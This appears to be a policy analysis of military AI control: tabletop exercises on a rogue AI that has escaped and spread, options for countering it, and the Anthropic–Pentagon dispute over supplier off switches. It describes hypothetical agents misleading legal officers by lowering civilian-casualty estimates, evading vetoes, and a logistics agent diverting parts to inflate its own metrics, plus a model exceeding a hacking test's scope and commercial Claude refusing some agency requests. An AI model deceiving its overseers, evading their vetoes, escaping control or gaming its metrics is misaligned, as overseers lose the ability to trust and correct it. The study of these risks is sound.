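Little of this applies to the software inside a homing missile. A recognition network assigns labels to images and cannot read an order, plan around a refusal or open a fake account. Its failures are malfunctions that testing and narrow limits can reduce.

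Much more carries over to agents in a headquarters, because they would work as Mythos 5 did, through software, messages and other people's approval. Suppose a legal officer keeps rejecting a strike that an agent's plan depends on. The agent could resubmit the target with a lower estimate of civilian deaths, or send it to a different officer. Hamilton's drone kills its operator, but an agent that needs its operator's signature would gain more by misleading them.

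The British test's figure of ten runs in 122 comes from hacking exercises with the filters off, so it doesn't carry over to a planning agent with other tools and instructions. The test setting was less artificial than it sounds, however. iTnews notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the classifiers built into the generally available Fable 5. The exercise also asked the models to attack some things and not others, as any army would.

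Oversight would often be weaker in the field. UK AISI caught the agent by monitoring the network from a secure office. A headquarters could monitor its planning software in the same way, but operators cannot monitor a drone when the enemy has jammed its link.

### The case for calling it Hollywood

The War Zone observes that American officers usually reject comparisons with the Terminator films. They have good reasons to, because the most famous case of a military AI turning on its operator never happened, while faulty identification has already killed aircrew and jamming has sent drones off course. A general with a limited number of testers can therefore justify assigning them to those two problems.

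Designers can also prevent most versions of Hamilton's story by building weapons that cannot fire without a coded approval, or outside a set area, whatever their software has learned. The weapons Selva knew in 2017 followed code that people had written and tested, so he could say that uncontrollable robots were far off.

Describing a machine as having a will might even make commanders less careful, because they could blame the machine. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in his article with Nguyen that the right approach to military AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable. NSPM-11 takes the same approach, emphasising the chain of command.

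These arguments are convincing for most weapons now in service but much weaker for agents. A score that rises when the veto disappears is enough to create the drone problem. The drone doesn't have to become self-aware or see humans as the enemy, as the network in the films does. The military's slow pace in building weapons also offers little protection if it gets its agents from commercial companies. UK AISI published its follow-up in October, more than two months after the July test. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target, a newly released model could be in use in headquarters before anyone had finished a comparable investigation.

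Accountability also depends on control, because a commander can fairly answer for an agent only if she can find out whether it obeyed her. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range for national security uses. In a useful exercise there, a person would refuse an agent permission to do something it needs to do to reach its objective, and testers would then check whether it complied, using records it cannot alter.

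## Exercises in which an AI is the attacker

Researchers use tabletop exercises to study how a government would respond to an AI agent that had already escaped, since engineers can't test that the way they test an agent's response to a refusal. RAND has published probably the most detailed account of such an exercise. In that exercise the machines are the enemy, whereas the players in RAND's 2020 wargame commanded autonomous machines themselves.

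*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, an expert briefed the group, and the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

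### An attack without a culprit

The story begins in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

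All four groups debated who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

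The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. A president who had rushed forces towards Taiwan could hardly ask Beijing a few days later to help shut down infected networks. But if China had launched the attack, opening American networks to Chinese investigators would help the attacker.

The groups therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The prospect of a second attack made the groups more willing to accept aggressive or disruptive steps.

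The players also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but in every run they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and who made them, then persuade the manufacturers, some of them foreign, to act within hours or days. The players did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors.

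### A week later

The second phase is set one week later. The players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

The players now cared less about punishing an attacker and more about containing one. All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted diplomats to set up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis. But they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos.

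Every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Every group also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the existing ones could not be recovered. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably also compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would leave the government without a reliable way to coordinate its response.

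Some of the requests would have been routine against a human enemy but were odd against an AI. The players wanted rules of engagement for an enemy that exists mainly in computer networks. They also wanted to understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology so that they could communicate with it. An enemy is hard to deter or bargain with when nobody knows what it wants to gain or fears losing.

Players disagreed most sharply about the public's role, which two of the groups chose to discuss. Some thought a threat on this scale called for something like civil defence, in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the damage worse. Neither group reached a consensus on this, but both agreed the government would need a plan for what to tell people.

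Two groups also considered whether the government should have required shutdown switches in networked products earlier, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some players suggested building the switch physically into the machine, presumably because an agent that controlled the software could otherwise block it. But if somebody had to press each switch by hand, shutting down a million delivery robots would be slow.

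### What the players wanted ready in advance

Many players concluded that if AI agents were responsible and had already spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible, so they mostly advised preparation. Smith and colleagues prioritised three measures: the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The plan would cover finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots.

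The players were unsure who should do the rapid analysis. Most AI talent works for private companies, so the government might have to rely on partnerships with AI laboratories. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. In all four runs, at least some players wanted plans to quickly develop AI for cyberdefence, which would mean responding to a loss of control over AI agents by deploying more of them.

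The report presents these as needs that the players expressed and as possible areas for research and investment, not as firm recommendations. RAND has not tested whether any of them would have changed the outcome.

### How the design shapes the result

The report's main finding is that a government must be able to identify the attacker quickly. But the script hid the attacker's identity and made the players deal with that uncertainty first, so almost any group would have asked who did it. The players' judgment that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because it would apply to a real attack that any of several enemies could have launched.

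The script also leaves out working out who is responsible, which would be the hardest part of a real crisis. After a week, the players are told as fact that AI agents carried out the attack. A real committee would get disputed evidence, and a government that had ordered the attack, or had lost control of its own cyber weapon, would have strong reason to blame a rogue AI. When the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test went wrong in July 2026, the institute was monitoring its own systems. Most investigators would not have that advantage and would start with about as little information as the software maintainer affected by the test.

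In the published summary of the script, nobody owns the agents, so the players mainly chose defences against intruders. A ministry whose own planning agent went wrong would have other options, such as withdrawing the agent's permissions or cutting off its computing power. It would also face the awkward question of who had approved the agent. Robot Insurgency contains little about that case, which is the one military procurement officers can do most about.

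The players were also an uneven group.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations made up 33 of the 50 players, and 11 of the 17 officials played in the fourth run. Comparing that run with the others might have shown whether officials react differently from people who study AI for a living, but the report pools the results and doesn't identify the groups when only one or two raised a point. Not knowing who raised which points also weakens the finding that no adequate response plan exists, since a junior analyst might not know about one, particularly if it were classified.

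The players also had little time. In a two-hour session with 12 players, each could speak for at most ten minutes, even without any briefings. People with so little time tend to use what they already know, and these players seem to have done so, drawing on deterrence, a coalition, a back channel, rules of engagement and a list from the Department of Homeland Security. A group with a week and a technical staff might have proposed less familiar measures, or discovered that the familiar ones fail.

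Smith and colleagues mention several limits of the exercise in different places. They made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. RAND analysts picked out the key issues afterwards from notes, which recorded both the needs that players stated and those that a discussion implied. The list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and RAND wants many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best. The team also says it "chose to lean into" loss of control because the possible damage is large, even though it is unclear how such an event would unfold.

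RAND made that choice, and it funded this project itself, as it had its study of hijacked robots. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, two of the best-known funders of AI-safety research. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings, but they may still affect which crises anyone can afford to rehearse.

Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". This is a fair but partial answer to the complaint that the story is far-fetched. The lack of a back channel to Beijing is a real gap whether or not robots ever attack Los Angeles. But a ministry has to divide its budget between this danger and others, so it also needs to estimate how likely each one is, and repeating the exercise can't provide that estimate.

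RAND's next step could address some of these weaknesses. The team plans to run the scenario again with groups that have, for example, the ability to attribute the attack quickly. If those groups made different decisions from groups without it, RAND would have more than players' statements as evidence that attribution matters.

### When the opponent is China

By Girven's count, RAND had run exercises in the series 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Most of what RAND has published concerns human rivals or human misuse. Girven promised later reports on some of the scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. The first to appear covered Two Moonshots, which has no rogue machine.

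Predd, Chessen and Smith ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential* (2025). In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second phase, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

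To compete with China, the players often tried to speed up AI development. They advocated investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. They were also more inclined to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

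Other players worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind, and were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The same split could easily occur in a real committee, and it would affect how much a new military model was tested before use.

Comparing Two Moonshots with Robot Insurgency gives only weak evidence that a human rival makes officials accelerate and a rogue AI makes them cooperate, because one is a race, the other is an attack, and different people played them. The first phase of Robot Insurgency is a better test, because the same players considered whether China or an AI had caused the same 26 deaths. Suspicion of China led them towards mobilisation, while suspicion of an AI led them towards cooperation with Beijing. The most plausible danger in the whole series may be that a government blames China for something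 an uncontrolled agent did.

A simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also combined the two threats. It started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI, according to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*. These additions are realistic, since intelligence services would certainly look for foreign involvement. They also give players who are uncomfortable dealing with the AI a more familiar problem to work on.

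Exercises about misuse produce many of the same requests as Robot Insurgency. In three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed. A rival model then appeared with equal abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that officials wanted independent expert evaluations of AI, a review of how exposed their infrastructure was, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They also wanted to agree beforehand on what counts as a national crisis, because they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

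The overlap is a good argument for buying these things, since they would help in more than one kind of emergency. It also means that the requests reveal little about rogue AI in particular. Only a few items on the Robot Insurgency list, such as a way to counterattack against the agents or to understand their aims, apply only when an AI is the attacker, and the players had the fewest ideas for those.

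RAND has run exercises about misuse more often. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, people misused AI to create new biological threats, and the accidental release of an AI-generated virus led to a pandemic.

### Weapons against a rogue AI

A month after the Robot Insurgency report, RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper assumes that an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to human welfare or to the survival of governments. It assesses three of the more drastic countermeasures, which somebody could, in principle, carry out quickly and without other countries' consent.

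Vermeer considered three ways to stop a rogue AI: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes far above the ground; a shutdown of the global internet; and a "tool AI", a specialised system that people would deploy against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of them is reliable, and that each brings great uncertainty, has catastrophic side effects and would be very hard to carry out.

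An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy servers would also damage power grids and hospitals, and an AI with copies on several continents might survive it. The internet cannot be shut down from one place because it consists of many thousands of separate networks, and people coordinating a response would need it themselves. A tool AI would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue system while remaining under control, which is the problem the government had already failed to solve.

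Vermeer describes the work as preliminary, but its pessimism fits what the players said when they brainstormed about pulse weapons and had no better answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vermeer also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report with three others and led RAND's study of hijacked robots. A small group at one institute has produced much of the public American work on fighting a rogue AI, so outsiders have done little to test the group's shared assumptions.

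### What governments have rehearsed

Canada's government has discussed the subject more openly than most. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The scenarios include a loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Participants explored what such futures would mean for national security, but they did not have to make a president's decisions under time pressure. The workshop is therefore evidence of what Canadian officials were willing to consider, but not of how they would act.

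No government, armed force or NATO body appears to have publicly described an exercise in 2026 in which an AI system itself misbehaves. They may hold such exercises in secret. In the public exercises, AI is a tool that somebody controls.

The clearest example comes from the US Army, which brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for a half-day tabletop exercise set in an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives the purpose as speeding up the adoption of AI agents for cyberdefence. That purpose leaves no obvious place for an agent that ignores the defenders using it, even though this is when the Army could learn about the problem with the least risk.

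In November, NATO's cyberdefence centre in Estonia introduced AI agents into its training for offensive cyber operations, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). In what seems to be the same exercise, NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). In an earlier exercise in Poland, NATO and Ukraine practised against Russian cyberattacks that used AI, according to a Ukrainian news report from June, *НАТО ледь перемогло Україну під час навчань з ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026).

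On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which an AI was the attacker. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which apparently describes the same event, reports that the players weighed responses to simulated attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. Red Kraken was meant to imitate a human government, so its attacks on the United States were a sign that it was working properly.

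Officials have reasons for these choices. Russia and China carry out cyberattacks now, and an exercise has to train people for what they will probably face. But an exercise about a misbehaving AI could also be realistic, without superintelligence or a robot uprising. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on national competition, argues that much strategic thinking about AI has concentrated on extreme futures and paid too little attention to frequent "normal AI accidents". The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. The paper's examples from business include agents that leaked sensitive information and others that wiped companies' code.

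A military version could use a mundane scenario, such as a logistics agent that diverts spare parts for three weeks to improve its own performance figures. The players would have to notice the diversion, work out whether an error, an intruder or the agent's own objective caused it, and decide whether to switch the agent off in the middle of a deployment. They would also need records from the company that built the model.

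Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were running their own scenarios of a runaway AI and drawing up contingency plans. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share.

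## Suppliers who can switch a system off

A developer that can withhold information about a model can sometimes also withhold the model. American weapons policy hardly considered this before 2026. Directive 3000.09's list of causes of failure includes an enemy who infiltrates the supply chain, but not a supplier who openly refuses to let its product do certain things. In 2026 this failure mode rose faster in American policy than any other, from a disagreement over a contract term in January to the subject of a presidential memorandum by June.

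### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon already relied on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, when the disagreement became public. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that Anthropic was for a time the only AI company approved for classified military use.

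Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then made "any lawful use" a standard term in every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Under that term, the law and the department's own policies limit how the armed forces use a model, and the supplier cannot set further limits.

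Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

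At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

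### Who is entitled to refuse

Hegseth mainly objected to what he described as Anthropic's attempt "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump called the company itself "out-of-control". Their language reflects a serious argument about the chain of command. Voters choose a president, who directs the defence secretary, who directs commanders, so each of them answers to somebody. A company that forbids a lawful operation takes over part of the decision, although commanders cannot overrule it or voters dismiss it.

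In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the company had claimed a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If they did say this, the Pentagon's alarm is easy to understand, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to grant an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

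Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic had a different reason for each of its two limits. It set the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because it believed that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is the familiar worry about malfunction, but Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide whether a model is reliable enough.

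Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways "that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. This concern does not fit any of the five failure modes, because a government that used Claude for mass surveillance would have full control of it. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is a reason to turn down a customer but not evidence about what a model can do.

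The government's argument is strongest once the armed forces depend on a model. A supplier that refuses a contract delays them, but one that changes its mind after headquarters have reorganised their work around its product could make an operation fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes roughly this distinction in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's limits were a poor example of a supplier changing its mind, however, because the Pentagon's terms had always included them.

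Some former defence leaders did not see a threat to the chain of command. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined the Institute for Security and Technology in a separate brief.

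### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic apparently could not have switched off Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it. The company gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it only supplies the model to the department or a main contractor, and afterwards cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving. The limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

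A supplier's power therefore depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can do during an operation | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own computers | Block requests, change the model or close the account | The same |
| On computers run for the government, like Claude Gov | Very little | Refuse to supply a newer model, or train it to refuse more |
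| On the military's own computers, from openly published weights | Nothing | Stop publishing newer versions |

The quarrel with Anthropic drew attention to the developer, but the cloud company that owns the data centre may still be able to cut off a model that its developer cannot access.

A developer's training can also cause a system to refuse a request without anyone at the company deciding to deny service at the time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A trained refusal like this would look much like a malfunction to a soldier. Nobody at the company would have chosen to obstruct the mission, and the company might not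 know it had happened.

The Pentagon's other example was a question that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor in January 2026 about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI disputes. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". But Anthropic did not deny service in this case. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

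The government made the only wholesale withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Its central purchasing agency suspended them immediately on 27 February. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used them, and Treasury staff had lost access by the end of the following week.

The government's account of the danger changed as the cases went on. In March it cited back doors and sabotage during operations. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the court set aside the "kill switch" and consider the model's unpredictability. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and on a "very real prospect of new red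 lines". Unpredictability affects every large language model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out one company. Distrust of the company can explain it, but no test of a model can confirm or remove that distrust.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

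| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| View of the risk | Nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Continued use of Claude was a risk, whatever Anthropic's motives |
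| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The government had considered declaring the company essential to national security, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Her reasoning is persuasive about sabotage but less so about dependence, because a ministry can want a product badly and still fear relying on its maker.

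The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully, as CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading the company's good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic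 does it".

The majority also addressed the evidence that Anthropic had no off switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. In this subtler version of supplier denial, the armed forces have to keep upgrading and so keep depending on whoever trains the next model. This is also a more accurate account of how Claude Gov worked than the one in Michael's memorandum. But every developer shapes its models through training, including those that accept "any lawful use", so the Pentagon would depend on Anthropic's replacements in the same way.

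Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, and thought it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described other threats.

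On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending at that date, and the exclusion remains in force. The California ruling does not lift the exclusion, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over exclusions under the 2018 law.

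### Companies and adversaries in one clause

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, extended the Pentagon's demand to every AI supplier. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The 2010 law was about an adversary, and the 2018 law about any person. NSPM-11 names companies and puts them ahead of enemies. A practical reason to treat companies and enemies alike is that a unit that loses its targeting software in a battle is equally exposed whether an intruder or a supplier shut it down. An intruder might even do it through the supplier, by stealing the credentials the company uses to send updates. Taking away the company's power to disable a system also denies that power to anyone who breaks into the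 company.

Suppliers and enemies who can disable a system call for different defences. Encryption and tamper-proof hardware do little against a supplier that holds legitimate keys, and a contract does not restrain an enemy. A supplier will usually announce its terms in advance, and the buyer can negotiate them or go elsewhere. A ministry that treats both as the same threat may take an open disagreement as an early sign of sabotage. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon had claimed to do roughly this.

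The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch would not satisfy it. But the memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contract can only penalise a company for using an off switch, not remove its ability to do so. Taken literally, the clause would require the government to hold its own copy of each model and run it on computers that no company can shut down. The clause also leaves unclear whether training a model to refuse certain lawful orders would count as a way for its developer to "prevent use".

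The words about approval come directly after "materially modify", and on the narrowest reading they apply only to modification. On that reading, a company could modify a model with the government's consent but could not hold an off switch even if the government wanted it to. The Next Web reads the words more broadly, as barring a company from disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval, even if the company has safety concerns. The published text contains no exception for such concerns.

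The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year if they need the company, so the government expects to depend on some suppliers it would rather drop. Ending a contract, like a supplier switching off its system, takes the model away from the forces that use it, but the government chooses the date.

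A second supplier is a less drastic remedy, and the memorandum calls for models from several. Officials don't have to judge anybody's motives to adopt it. But staff who know how one model behaves may misjudge another, and the Pentagon has to keep the backup model tested and up to date.

The clause does not protect allies that buy American models. It requires approval from the US government, so an allied ministry would depend on both that government and the company.

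### When withdrawal is the safeguard

Suppose several headquarters use the same planning agent. Two months after delivery, the developer's researchers find that the agent sometimes lowers its estimates of civilian deaths after a legal officer rejects a strike. If the agent ran on the developer's computers, the company could block the behaviour or restore an earlier version that day. Under NSPM-11, the company would need the government's approval to change the agent and should not be able to switch it off.

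Good arguments support the rule even in this case. The developer doesn't know what the agent is doing that day, and a sudden shutdown might leave a convoy without a route or a hospital without supplies. A hurried fix could also introduce a new fault into software that the Pentagon has tested. Unlike the company's engineers, officers can weigh these dangers, so the decision to stop the agent should probably belong to the military.

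Approval resolves the conflict only if the person who gives it understands the problem and can act quickly. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude Gov, so it might discover a fault without knowing that the fault had already affected an operation. Officers might notice odd results without recognising them as a known fault. The published memorandum does not specify who approves a change, how soon they must decide, or whether a developer must report what it finds. Later guidance or the classified annex may do so.

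Approving a replacement is also harder than approving an ordinary software update. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The new version would be one too, so officials would have to judge it by its behaviour in tests. Meanwhile, headquarters would either keep using the old version or go without an agent.

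Both sides might also have reasons to keep quiet. A developer that asked three times in a year for its model to be withdrawn might worry that officials would call this a pattern of conduct. An official who had followed the January strategy, which warned about moving too slowly, would be reluctant to remove an agent that commanders liked.

A safer arrangement would give the military the off switch and the developer a duty to warn, with a named official who must answer each warning within a fixed time. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would cover part of this by requiring operators to be able to intervene in a system or terminate it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A model like Claude Gov has no other emergency stop, because its developer cannot reach it. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault, the model would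 keep running until somebody in the government turned it off.

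## Fiction that armed forces read and commission

Three years before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the British Ministry of Defence published "A model peace" in *Stories From Tomorrow* (2023), a collection that its research laboratory, Dstl, commissioned from the American writers August Cole and P. W. Singer. In the story, the founder of a data company is hosting peace talks and wants the data that the losing side holds on its own population and others. He tells a British minister that if he doesn't get it, his company will stop serving every government that depends on it, and she gives in. Cole and Singer foresaw this dependence but imagined a different dispute, in which the founder wants more power over people's data, whereas Anthropic wanted to limit what a government could do with its model.

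Armed forces commission fiction to make officers think about threats that don't exist yet. Practitioners call it useful fiction or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". Officers also borrow from films the military didn't commission, as General Selva did with his "terminator conundrum".

### Seven well-known works

| Work | What happens | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
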